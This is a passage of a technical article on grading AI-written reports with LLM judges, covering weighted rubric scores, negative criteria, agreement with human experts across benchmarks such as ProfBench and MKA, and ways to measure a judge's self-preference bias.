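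A judge's reasoning can also lead to a false pass. One chemistry criterion requires the report to define the theoretical amount of hydrazine as the amount of electrons divided by the number of electrons involved. The report never gave this definition, but it divided by four in a calculation. The judge answered yes because the calculation "effectively defines" the quantity, while the expert answered no. A stricter judge would have agreed with the expert, but many chemists might agree with the judge, and a clearer criterion would specify whether using the formula is enough.

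There is less evidence from 2026. Wang and colleagues last updated their leaderboard of judges in September 2025. Tkachenko and colleagues compared newer models, but not with reasoning switched on and off. They chose GPT-5 mini at low effort as their regular judge, and with their prompt it agreed with the experts at least as well as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rao and Callison-Burch call the evidence on reasoning mixed and let the user adjust the setting.

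A small amount of reasoning seems a sensible default for grading an investment memo. Higher effort is worth trying on criteria that involve calculations or checks across the whole document, but judging by the finance evidence, it could make other verdicts worse.

### The weighted score

Once the judge has given its verdicts, the rest is arithmetic. ProfBench gives a critical criterion a weight of 4, a major one 3, a minor one 2 and an additional one 1. The report's score is

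score = (sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The rubric below is an illustration. The criteria on liquidity, replication and vaccines are slightly shortened from ProfBench's rubric for the IFFIm memo. The other two criteria and all the weights are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States that IFFIm, rather than Gavi, issues the bonds | 4 | Yes |
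| States that a breach of the liquidity policy could hurt IFFIm's rating profile | 3 | Yes |
| Notes that copying IFFIm takes strong donor support, a robust risk framework and proven impact | 3 | No |
| Consists mostly of prose | 2 | Yes |
| States that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments | 1 | Yes |

The weights add up to 13 and the memo earns 10 points, so it scores 10/13, or 76.9%. If the judge mistakenly answers no on the critical criterion, the score falls by about 31 percentage points to 6/13, or 46.2%. The same mistake on the vaccine criterion would lower the score by about 8 points.

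Real rubrics are much less sensitive. With ProfBench's average of about 31 criteria and its usual mix, the weights total about 90, so a critical criterion accounts for roughly 4.4 points of a task's score and about 0.1 points of the average over 40 tasks.

This stability has a drawback. A memo that fails one critical criterion and passes everything else still scores about 96%, even if that failure would stop a bank from using the memo. The formula has no way to mark a requirement as essential. Two minor criteria also count as much as one critical criterion, whereas Rubricon weights critical, major and minor criteria at 5, 3 and 1, so it takes five. Neither scale is obviously right, but anyone using a score to decide whether a report is fit to send should look at the critical failures separately.

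Wang and colleagues checked the formula by computing scores from the experts' verdicts and from the official judge's verdicts on the same reports.

| Generator | Experts' verdicts | Judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| Grok 4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 46.1 | 46.8 |

The scores differ by at most 1.3 points, because many of the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. The ranking is also the same. But o3's lead over Grok 4 grows from 0.9 points to 3.0, so even errors this small can make a near tie look like a clear win.

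Different judges can also give the same reports very different scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade reports by three commercial research tools on 65 questions about AI, using weights from 1 to 3. OpenAI's tool scored 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77.1% with Gemini 3 Flash, though both judges ranked the three tools in the same order. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it, and scores from different judges shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

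### Negative points and missing verdicts

Suppose the IFFIm rubric also has the criterion "States that investors in IFFIm's bonds face no risk", with a weight of −4. Tkachenko and colleagues' formula adds this weight to the numerator when the memo makes that claim, but always leaves it out of the denominator. The memo that scored 10/13 (76.9%) keeps that score if it doesn't make the claim and drops to 6/13 (46.2%) if it does.

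The denominator leaves out negative weights so that a perfect report scores 100%. If it included the −4, it would be 9, and a perfect memo would score 13/9, or 144%. If it included the −4 as a positive 4, it would be 17, and a perfect memo would score only 13/17, or 76%.

Rewording the fault as a positive criterion, "Does not state that investors face no risk", changes the scores even if the weight stays at 4. The memo would then score 14/17 (82.4%) without the fault and 10/17 (58.8%) with it. The penalty shrinks from 31 percentage points to 24 because the extra criterion raises the total. A blank page would score 4/17 (23.5%) because it doesn't contain the statement, whereas with negative points it would score zero.

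Negative weights also reverse the effect of leniency, because each mistaken yes takes points away. The same judge can therefore look lenient or harsh depending on how many of a rubric's criteria describe faults.

A score can fall below zero. A memo that satisfied only the vaccine criterion and also committed the fault would get (1 − 4)/13, or −23%. Autorubric raises negative scores to zero, which makes them easier to read but hides the difference between a useless memo and a harmful one. Tkachenko and colleagues kept negative scores when they used scores to train a model, where that difference is useful. If a rubric contains only penalties, Autorubric starts the report at 100% and subtracts a share for each fault.

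A judge may also be unable to reach a verdict. Autorubric lets it answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user decides how to score that answer. In the example, suppose the judge gives this answer for the replication criterion instead of no. If the criterion counts as zero, the memo still scores 10/13. If the program skips the criterion, as Autorubric does in most of its published tests, its weight is also removed from the denominator, and the memo scores 10/10. Skipping makes sense when a fault in the criterion prevents a verdict. But when the memo doesn't discuss the point, it has not met the criterion, and the judge should answer no.

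## Checking the judge against human experts

Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges gave the same research tool scores of 62.0% and 77.1%. The scores alone don't show which is closer to the truth. Finding out requires having experts grade some of the same reports and comparing their verdicts with the judges'.

Google DeepMind checked an LLM judge against human experts for *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 professional tasks that mostly ask for files such as PDFs, slide decks and spreadsheets. The team took one model's work on 50 of the tasks. Three experts separately graded each piece of work without knowing which model had produced it, giving a pass or fail on each criterion and a written reason. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, graded the same work three times. This let the team compare the judge with the experts, and the experts with one another.

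Several details of this design are worth copying. Experts should not know which model wrote a memo or how the judge graded it, because they may be swayed by the model's reputation or go along with the judge. More than one expert has to grade the same items, because a disagreement between the judge and a single expert could be the expert's mistake. The sample should resemble the reports that the judge will grade later, because a judge that spots the obvious faults in poor memos may miss the subtler ones in good memos.

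Singh and colleagues deliberately gave the judge only the request, the finished work and the rubric, while the experts could also open the task's input files. If the judge still agrees with the experts, the criteria must contain most of what a grader needs to know.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose an expert and a judge each give 100 verdicts on some strong IFFIm memos. These numbers are invented:

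| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: yes | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Expert: no | 7 | 3 | 10 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the expert agree. Here it is (87 + 3)/100, or 90%, even though the judge passed seven of the ten failures the expert found. A judge that answered yes every time would also have an accuracy of 90%.

*Balanced accuracy* gives the expert's yeses and noes equal weight by averaging the judge's accuracy on each. The judge matches 87 of the 90 yeses (96.7%) and 3 of the 10 noes (30%), so its balanced accuracy is 63.3%. The judge that always outputs yes gets 50%.

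*Macro-F1* is similar, but it also counts how often the judge is wrong when it gives a particular answer. The F1 score for an answer is

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + false passes + false fails)

where "correct" counts only the verdicts on which both graders gave that answer. For yes, this is 174/(174 + 10), or 94.6%. For no, it is 6/(6 + 10), or 37.5%. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 66.0%.

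*Kappa* asks how much better the agreement is than chance. The expert says yes 90% of the time and the judge 94%. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say yes 84.6% of the time (0.90 × 0.94) and both would say no 0.6% of the time (0.10 × 0.06), so they would agree on 85.2% of verdicts. Then

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.852) ÷ 0.148 = 0.32

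Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that always says yes gets 0.

Kappa has a weakness, which is that it depends on the share of criteria the reports satisfy. For example, a judge that gets 90% of the expert's passes and 90% of the expert's fails right has a kappa of 0.80 if the expert passes half of the criteria. If the expert passes 90% of them, kappa falls to 0.59 and macro-F1 falls from 90% to about 79%, even though the judge is just as good. Accuracy and balanced accuracy stay at 90%.

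The two error rates behind balanced accuracy are often more useful than any single summary. In MKA, the judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed. Anyone using the judge to screen work for mistakes would care mainly about the first rate. Overall, the judge agreed with an individual expert 96.2% of the time. Chance agreement was 57.6%, so its kappa was about 0.91.

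### What the experts' own disagreement shows

A judge's agreement with experts means little unless we know how often the experts agree with each other. People often call the experts' agreement rate the human ceiling, reasoning that a judge can't be expected to agree with experts more often than they agree with one another.

A judge can exceed the ceiling set by how often experts agree with each other. Suppose every criterion has a right answer, and two experts each get 5% of them wrong, independently. They will agree on about 90.5% of the criteria, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 95%. A judge that only reaches the ceiling therefore makes about as many errors as one expert.

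In *SLR-Eval* (2026), LLM judges agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. The benchmark asks models to review design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and its rubrics come from the criticisms that each project's maintainers made at the time. Two human reviewers graded 28 of the models' responses, giving 852 verdicts each. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single judge verdict agreed with a human one 89.9% of the time. With this many verdicts, the 0.3-point difference is too small to be meaningful. On the 763 criteria where the two humans agreed, the majority of nine verdicts from three judges matched them 95.8% of the time.

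MKA's experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of criteria. Singh and colleagues expected this because their criteria state the exact value, tolerance or field that the work must contain. The judge agreed with an expert on 96.2% of criteria, so it disagreed about 19 times as often as a second expert did (3.8% versus 0.2%). Singh and colleagues describe the judge's agreement as 96.4% of the human figure, which makes the two sound nearly equal.

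Verdicts in finance are often less clear-cut. The three analysts in Luan and colleagues' study of financial research reports were unanimous on about 77% of their verdicts, while MKA's three experts were unanimous on 99.7%. For investment memos, the upper limit on a judge's agreement with experts will probably be closer to 77%, unless its criteria are as precise as MKA's.

Agreement drops further when graders are given no criteria. In GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), experts compared two pieces of work and chose the better one or called a tie. Two graders received full credit for making the same choice, half credit if only one called a tie, and none for opposite choices. On this measure, agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and the automated grader.

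The scale makes both scores look better than they are, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would earn at least half credit each time and so score at least 50%. The automated grader scores about 16 points above that baseline. The experts, who are not very consistent themselves, score about 21 points above it, so the automated grader's margin is about three quarters of theirs.

OpenAI built the grader on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own responses. Good work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's, which could explain part of the drop. But that difficulty should affect the experts too, and the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies. A benchmark that compares OpenAI's models with their rivals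 should therefore not rely on the average agreement of 65.7%.

An even looser design lets each grader decide what a good answer contains. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. Their pipeline turns each case's official teaching solution into a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers. To check the result, three people trained in grading such cases each wrote their own rubric before seeing a model's answer, then used that rubric to grade it. They saw the automated rubric and score only after grading.

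The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human ones and were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. They fell within ten points of a human's score 40% of the time, while two humans' scores were that close 46.7% of the time. The judge's result looks respectable, but it rests on only ten answers. Three human graders scored them, giving 30 comparisons of each kind, so the gap between 40% and 46.7% is a difference of only two comparisons.

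The graders also rated 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weaker evidence because they had already read the judge's reasoning, which might have persuaded them. The one score that a grader rejected was for an answer that the humans had scored anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Why the figures do not form a league table

The table puts these results next to ProfBench's.

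| Study | What the graders did | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Pass or fail on precise criteria, 50 pieces of work | 96.2% agreement | 99.8% |
| *SLR-Eval* | Yes or no on maintainers' criticisms, 852 criteria | 89.9% agreement | 89.6% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Choice between two pieces of work, half credit for ties | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% |
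| Patel and colleagues | Scores from each grader's own rubric, ten answers | 40% within ten points | 46.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes or no on ProfBench's criteria | Macro-F1 of 79.2 | Kappa of 0.912 |

These figures don't show that MKA has the best judge or that GDPval has a poor one, because the judges did different tasks. If they swapped tasks, their figures would probably swap too. MKA's judge had to check whether a stated value was in a file, while GDPval's had to compare two whole documents with no list of what mattered. Experts who spent over an hour on that same comparison often disagreed.

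The choice of sample also affects the results. Singh and colleagues kept only criteria with high weights and removed some that the work easily passed, so that there would be enough failures to study. They warn that the 96.2% may not apply to minor formatting checks. Patel and colleagues' result depends on the rubrics as much as on the judge, because a human's score could differ from the automated one if the judge was wrong or if the human had a different view of what the answer should contain.

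One can compare the gap between the judge and the experts within each study, provided that both figures use the same measure. In SLR-Eval, the gap is about zero. ProfBench's published figures use two different measures, so they need converting first.

### ProfBench's judges are further from the experts than they look

Wang and colleagues asked two more experts from the same field to grade 1,127 of the pairs again. Agreement among the graders was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two graders. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 79.2. Kappa and macro-F1 are on different scales, so these two scores can't be compared directly.

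The experts judged that the reports met close to half of ProfBench's criteria (51.6% for o3's reports, 47.4% for Grok 4's and 45.2% for DeepSeek R1's). With such an even split, macro-F1 is almost the same as accuracy, and chance agreement is about 50%. The best judge's macro-F1 of 79.2 therefore means that it agreed with the expert on about 79% of verdicts, which is a kappa of about 0.58. Two experts agreed with each other on about 96% of verdicts, based on their kappa of 0.912.

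Newer models have not closed this gap. The highest kappa that Tkachenko and colleagues found on ProfBench in 2026 was also 0.58, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models got much better at most other things in that time, so a lack of intelligence is probably not what keeps the judges from matching human experts.

The results by field support this. These are the macro-F1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the best score that any judge achieved in each field:

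| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best judge in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Consulting | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Finance | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| Chemistry | 70.2 | 70.2 |

In physics, the strongest models did best, with GPT-5 at the top. In finance, Llama 4 Maverick scored highest, though this open model was well below the leaders overall. Both strong and weak judges seem to level off in the low 70s in finance and at about 70 in chemistry.

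One possible reason is that the criteria in these fields depend on information the judge doesn't have. ProfBench's judge is given only the report and one criterion, while the expert who gave the reference verdict had also written the task and the criterion, and knew what would count as meeting it. Some of the criteria or reference verdicts may also be wrong, as the ylide criterion seems to be. Separate figures for the experts' agreement in finance and chemistry would help to show which explanation is right. If the experts also disagree more in those fields, the criteria need work, and otherwise the judge needs to be given more information.

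### Three recurring errors

Wang and colleagues also read the official judge's reasoning when it disagreed with the expert. They describe three kinds of mistake, illustrated by the chemistry criteria on the ylide, hydrazine and diethyl ether.

The first problem is failing to recognise that two statements are equivalent. The ylide criterion is a poor example of this, since the judge's chemistry appears to be correct. But Singh and colleagues found that many of their judge's false fails occurred because it required particular wording where the experts accepted an equivalent.

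The judge also sometimes treats something the report only implies as stated. For example, it accepted a calculation as a definition of the theoretical amount of hydrazine. MKA's judge made a related mistake when it gave credit for a correct value that appeared somewhere in the work, even though the model's final answer was different. In a memo, that mistake could pass an analyst who mentions the right valuation as one scenario but recommends a purchase based on the wrong one.

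Finally, the judge can fail to combine facts from different parts of a report, which is how it missed the diethyl ether. This error is especially likely in long reports, because writers normally state an assumption once and then rely on it for many pages.

### Do systematic errors matter less?

Wang and colleagues argue that errors like these are systematic rather than random, so they may affect comparisons between models less than they affect the scores themselves. As support, they point out that the judge's total scores for the three generators differ from the experts' by 0.7 to 1.3 points.

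The argument works if the judge makes each kind of error equally often for every generator. Let *p* be the share of criteria that a report really satisfies, *f* the judge's false-pass rate and *g* its false-fail rate. The share that the judge will pass is, on average,

*f* + *p*(1 − *f* − *g*)

This always rises with *p* as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, so the better generator still comes first, but by a smaller margin. With the error rates of MKA's judge, a report that satisfies 95% of its criteria would score 93.4% on average, and one that satisfies 20% would score 25.3%. The gap between them would shrink from 75 points to 68.1.

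The three judge errors in ProfBench depend on how a report is written, and models write differently. One model may state its assumptions at the start, while another repeats them at every step. A judge that can't connect distant passages will repeatedly penalise the first model. A judge that accepts implied definitions will favour a model that calculates without explaining. These errors are systematic, so they would distort a ranking of the models.

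Random errors are in some ways less harmful, because they tend to cancel out over many criteria. Each generator's score on ProfBench's public half is based on 1,162 verdicts, of which the official judge gets about 21% wrong. If each wrong verdict were equally likely to be a false pass or a false fail, one kind would typically outnumber the other by 10 to 20. That would move the score by about one point, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues observed. Random errors alone would produce the small gaps in the totals, so the gaps are not evidence of systematic errors.

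The totals show that the judge has no large bias for or against any of these three generators, but they are less informative about models with similar scores. The judge widened o3's lead over Grok 4 from 0.9 points to 3.0, which random errors of this size could easily do. If two models score within three points of each other on a single set of reports, the judge's errors alone could explain the difference.

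### When the result depends on the judge

In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of three commercial research tools, both judges ranked the tools in the same order, but the first tool's lead over the second was statistically significant with only one judge. A company using a single judge could therefore have reported either a clear win or a tie, depending on which judge it used.

On a larger scale, Patel and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini grade three models' answers to all 615 questions. The three judges ranked the models identically overall and agreed almost perfectly on how far apart the models were, but they produced the same ranking on only 35% of individual questions.

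The overall result is reassuring for large benchmarks, although it comes from ranking only three models. The result for individual questions matters more to a bank choosing a model by testing candidates on a dozen of its own memos. With so few tasks, the judges' disagreements are much less likely to average out, and a different judge might well have picked a different winner.

Published margins of error usually understate this problem. In MKA, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6% on the harder criteria and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 5.5 points, so the two are already too close to rank. That interval accounts only for the choice of tasks. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, each model did each task once and the judge graded each result once, so the interval leaves out how much the models' work and the judge's grades would vary if repeated.

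The type of score also determines how accurate the judge has to be. Patel and colleagues report how often an answer satisfies every one of its criteria, which Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers did on 49.6% of questions. Their rubrics have about 14 criteria each. If a judge wrongly failed 2.1% of satisfied criteria, as MKA's did, and its errors were independent, it would fail about a quarter of perfect answers. With MKA's own rubrics, which have about 71 criteria, it would fail nearly four fifths of them. Singh and colleagues decided not to report this kind of score, partly because a single wrong verdict can change it.

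### What to publish about a judge

Readers can't tell how much to trust a score unless they know how the judge performed and on what. Anyone who publishes scores from a judge should include:

- the judge's exact model and version, its reasoning setting and its full prompt, as well as whether it saw the request, the source documents or the other criteria;
- how many verdicts it gave on each criterion, and how the program combined them;
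- how many tasks, reports and criteria the experts graded, which generators wrote the reports, and whether the team left out any criteria;
- who the experts were, what they could see that the judge couldn't, and whether they knew the generator or the judge's verdict;
- the four counts of the confusion table, from which readers can work out accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa for themselves;
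- the same counts for each field and each generator, because an average can hide a weakness like that of GDPval's grader on OpenAI's models;
- the experts' agreement with each other, on the same items and by the same measure;
- a margin of error that treats all the verdicts on one task as a group, since they tend to go wrong together;
- the generators' total scores and ranking according to the experts, the judge and at least one other judge.

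Most of this requires nothing extra once the experts have finished grading. The experts' verdicts are even more useful than the summaries, if the publisher can release them. Tkachenko and colleagues could test newer judges on ProfBench only because NVIDIA had released half of its experts' verdicts.

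## Measuring whether a judge favours its own family

*Self-enhancement bias*, or self-preference bias, is unjustified extra credit that a judge gives to its own reports or those of models in its family. It may be one reason why GDPval's GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. High marks for its own family don't prove that a judge is biased, because the reports may be better or the judge may be lenient with every model.

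The invented scores below show each cause on its own. A judge grades a memo it wrote and a rival's memo on the same task, and experts grade both.

| | Experts, judge's memo | Experts, rival's memo | Judge, own memo | Judge, rival's memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's memo is better | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| The judge is lenient | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| The judge is biased | 60% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

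A ten-point gap between the judge's two scores looks like favouritism, but the gap is the same when the judge's memo really is better. Nobody could distinguish those two cases from the judge's scores alone. Comparing the judge with the experts on its own memo isn't enough either, because a lenient judge and a biased judge both give that memo ten points too many. Separating the causes takes all four scores:

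bias = (judge − experts, on the judge's memo) − (judge − experts, on the rival's memo)

This gives 0 when the memo is better, 0 when the judge is lenient (10 − 10) and 10 when the judge is biased.

The causes can also occur together. Suppose the experts give the judge's memo 65% and the rival's 60%, while the judge gives them 80% and 68%. The judge over-grades its own memo by 15 points and the rival's by 8, so 7 points of its 12-point raw gap are bias. The other 5 are the difference in quality, as measured by the experts' scores.

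### ProfBench's bias index

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to three generators. For each one, they count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, subtract the expert's verdict from the judge's on every criterion, and average the differences. The result is the generator's average over-grading:

over-grading = (false passes − false fails) ÷ number of criteria

A *false fail* occurs when the judge says no where the expert said yes. The *bias index* is the largest of the three averages minus the smallest. GPT-4.1 over-grades o3 by 5.5 points, Grok 4 by 5.0 and DeepSeek R1 by 4.6, so its index is 5.5 − 4.6 = 0.9. For GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, the index is −0.7 − (−14.5) = 13.8.

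| Judge | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.0 | 6.1 | −1.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | −28.5 | −26.5 | −30.0 | 3.5 |
| ProfBench's official judge | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The index doesn't count leniency or harshness that a judge applies equally to all three generators. GPT-4.1 is about five points too generous to each of them and still has an index below 1. The Nemotron model is 26 to 30 points too harsh, yet its index is only 3.5. This is reasonable for a measure of fairness, because taking the same number of points from every generator doesn't change their ranking. But a judge with a low index can still be inaccurate, so Wang and colleagues subtract the index from macro-F1 to get each judge's overall score.

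The index also doesn't show whose reports gain, so a judge that treats generators unequally can have a high index without favouring its own family. GPT-4.1-nano has an index of 13.8, but the generator it marks down is o3, which also comes from OpenAI. Llama 3.1 8B has an index of 10.1, but none of the three generators came from its developer, Meta.

One remedy is to subtract the judge's average over-grading from its figure for each generator and keep the signs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) does this for every pairing of 12 judges and 12 generators. On ProfBench, the judge GPT-4.1-nano would then have −8.7 for o3, +3.7 for DeepSeek R1 and +5.1 for Grok 4, and the signs would show the direction of the bias.

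A subtler problem is that the index does not remove quality completely. If a judge has a false-pass rate *f* and a false-fail rate *g* for every generator, and a report really satisfies a share *p* of its criteria, the average over-grading is

*f* − *p*(*f* + *g*)

The judge's net over-grading falls as *p* rises, because a better report has fewer criteria that can be falsely passed and more that can be falsely failed. Suppose both error rates are 21%, about the rate at which the official judge disagrees with the experts overall. The judge would under-grade o3, whose reports satisfied 51.6% of the criteria, by 0.7 points and over-grade DeepSeek R1, at 45.2%, by 2.0 points. Its errors for the two models would therefore differ by 2.7 points, even though it applied the same standard to both.

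Favouritism towards the strongest generator could therefore offset this effect and leave the index near zero. With the official judge, also an OpenAI model, o3 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on over-grading instead of 2.7 points behind. This could be slight favouritism towards a related model, or chance.

### How much of the index is chance

Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for the bias index, but a rough estimate is possible. The judge's verdict minus the expert's is 0 when they agree and either +1 or −1 when they don't. If they disagree on 20% of verdicts, with false passes and false fails about equally common, the standard deviation of one difference is √0.20, or 0.447. Each generator has 1,162 verdicts, so the standard error of its average is

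0.447 ÷ √1,162 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

The index compares the largest and smallest of three such averages. For three independent draws from the same normal distribution, that range averages about 1.7 standard deviations. A judge with no bias would therefore typically have an index of about 2.2, and about one in twenty would have an index above 4.3.

This assumes that errors are independent, which is probably not quite true. If a judge misreads one part of a report, it may get several criteria wrong in the same direction. Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors on the same report would raise the standard error to about 2 points and the typical index to 3.4. However, if the judge wrongly passes all three reports on a vague criterion, the mistake raises all three averages equally and doesn't affect the index.

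This noise comes from having only 40 reports from each generator. Running the judge again doesn't reveal it, because the reports, criteria and expert verdicts stay the same.

Wang and colleagues test whether the official judge's index could be due to chance. They keep the judge's and experts' verdicts fixed, randomly reassign the labels showing which model wrote each report, and recalculate the index. They repeat this 10,000 times and get a p-value of 0.56 or more, so the real index is not unusual among those from random labels. This agrees with the rough estimate, since 0.5 is well within the range that chance can produce.

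But finding no evidence of bias doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. The difference between two generators' averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the test could easily miss a real advantage of two or three points, which would be enough to change the order of closely matched models. Wang and colleagues also report a small standard deviation across the three averages (0.22 points for the official judge) and a small gap between the open-weight generator and the two proprietary ones (0.15), but these figures come from the same three averages and are just as uncertain.

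By the same estimate, only about 4% of unbiased judges would have an index of 0.5 or less. But the paper covers nearly 60 combinations of judge and reasoning setting, so one or two scores that low would not be surprising even if no judge were exceptionally fair. Only the official judge and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which scored 0.3, are that low.

The official judge, which mixes high and low reasoning effort, scores 2.8 points higher overall than the same model at high effort throughout. The index accounts for 2.5 of those points and agreement with the experts for only 0.3. Both settings graded the same reports and probably made many of the same mistakes, so the comparison is less noisy than it might seem. Still, 2.5 points is a large advantage to give one judge over another for a difference that could be partly luck.

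The index is better used to reject judges with very large values, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement with experts and price are safer grounds for choosing among judges with indices below about 4. Reducing the index that an unbiased judge would typically get by chance from 2.2 to 0.5 would take about 20 times as many expert verdicts, or about 23,000 for each generator. Adding generators without increasing the number of verdicts for each makes the index harder to interpret, because a larger group has a wider range. With ten generators, an unbiased judge would typically have an index of about 4.

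### Comparing false passes

Pombal and colleagues also measure bias using only the criteria that a model's output has failed. They ask how often the judge passes these criteria anyway, and whether it does so more often for its own outputs. For each generator, the false-pass rate is

false passes ÷ criteria that the generator's outputs failed

The *HSPP ratio* (harmful self-preference propensity ratio) compares these rates:

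HSPP ratio for self = judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs ÷ its average rate on unrelated models' outputs

HSPP ratio for family = judge's average false-pass rate on its relatives' outputs ÷ its average rate on unrelated models' outputs

The family ratio excludes the judge's own outputs, and outputs from other models in its family don't count as unrelated. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria for every model is very lenient, but its ratio is still 1. Output quality affects the ratio less than it affects the bias index, because the ratio leaves out criteria that an output satisfies.

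Pombal and colleagues calculate the ratio on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The program's verdicts replace the experts'. GPT-5's outputs failed 32 instructions, and GPT-5 as judge passed seven of them, a rate of 0.219. Its average rate for the ten unrelated models was 0.149, so the ratio is

0.219 ÷ 0.149 = 1.47

GPT-5 wrongly passed seven of its own 32 failures. That rate is 47% higher than its rate for unrelated models, at which it would have passed about five. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so the data are consistent with GPT-5 being either much harsher or much more lenient when it grades itself. An unbiased judge would wrongly pass seven or more about one time in five.

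The interval is so wide because GPT-5 follows instructions well and so rarely fails, which leaves few failures from which to estimate the ratio. The same problem will often affect the models people most want to use as judges, since these tend to be the strongest. Pombal and colleagues calculate the interval by drawing 1,000 random samples of individual verdicts and recalculating the ratio for each. Errors on the same long report tend to be correlated, so sampling verdicts individually would probably give intervals that are too narrow for such reports.

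A ratio also doesn't show how much the bias changes a score. Suppose one judge wrongly passes 4% of the criteria its own reports fail and 2% of those other models' reports fail, while a second judge wrongly passes 50% and 40%. Their ratios are 2 and 1.25, but if each judge's own report fails 30% of its criteria, the extra false passes add 0.6 points to the first judge's score and 3 points to the second's. It is best to publish both rates alongside the ratio.

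The HSPP ratio also leaves out false fails. If a judge recognised paraphrases in its own family's reports but missed them in others, the ratio would still be 1, but the bias index would detect the favouritism. When a criterion describes a fault, the error that favours a report is wrongly marking the criterion as not met, so Pombal and colleagues count that error instead when they analyse HealthBench.

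Some failures are also harder to spot than others. A weak model might leave IFFIm's liquidity policy out of its memo, while a strong model might mention the policy but get the consequence wrong. A judge will make more mistakes on the strong model's memo, even if it has no preference for either. If the judge is the strong model, its ratio will be too high.

Pombal and colleagues try to control for this by comparing outputs that the 12 judges found about equally hard to grade, by comparing GPT-5 only with similarly capable models, and by using only criteria that both models failed. Self-preference weakened in some of these checks but did not disappear.

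### Using other models to estimate quality

Both the bias index and the HSPP ratio require trustworthy verdicts to compare with the judge's. When there are no experts or programs to supply them, researchers often use other language models. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a judge choose between its own answer and another model's. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also choose between the two answers, and their combined verdict is the "gold" judgment.

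Their model of the judge's choice is

probability that the judge picks its own answer = σ(*δ* + *b*)

where *δ* is the difference in quality between the two answers, *b* is the judge's bias and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Without bias, the probability would be σ(*δ*), which the gold judgments are meant to estimate. The DBG score is the average difference between the two:

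DBG = average of [σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*)]

The DBG score is the judge's win rate for itself minus its gold win rate. When Qwen2.5 72B competed with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, but its gold win rate was 54.5%. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which means it slightly undervalued its own answers. Comparing the two judges alone would have suggested self-preference, because Llama gave Qwen a win rate of only 50.0%.

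The method assumes that the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. Chen and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The overall win rate was 66% from the gold judges and 63% from the people, but the gold judges and the people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, a kappa of roughly 0.43. The gold judgments are therefore better suited to estimating an average than to picking the stronger answer in a given pair.

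A DBG score also depends on the opponent. When the two answers are equally good, a bias of *b* = 0.4 makes a judge choose its own answer about 10 percentage points more often. When *δ* = 2, an unbiased judge would already choose its own answer 88% of the time, and the same bias adds less than 4 points. DBG scores for different pairs of models are therefore hard to compare.

**Regression** uses outside ratings differently. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate self-preference while using a third party's ratings to control for quality. In its simplest form, such a regression is

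judge's score = general leniency + *s* × third party's score + *b* × (1 if the report is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + error

Fitting the equation to the data gives *b*, the estimated self-preference. A similar term can measure the effect of a model belonging to the judge's family. The method uses every score, not just failures or direct comparisons, and the slope *s* accounts for differences in how the judge and the third party use the scale.

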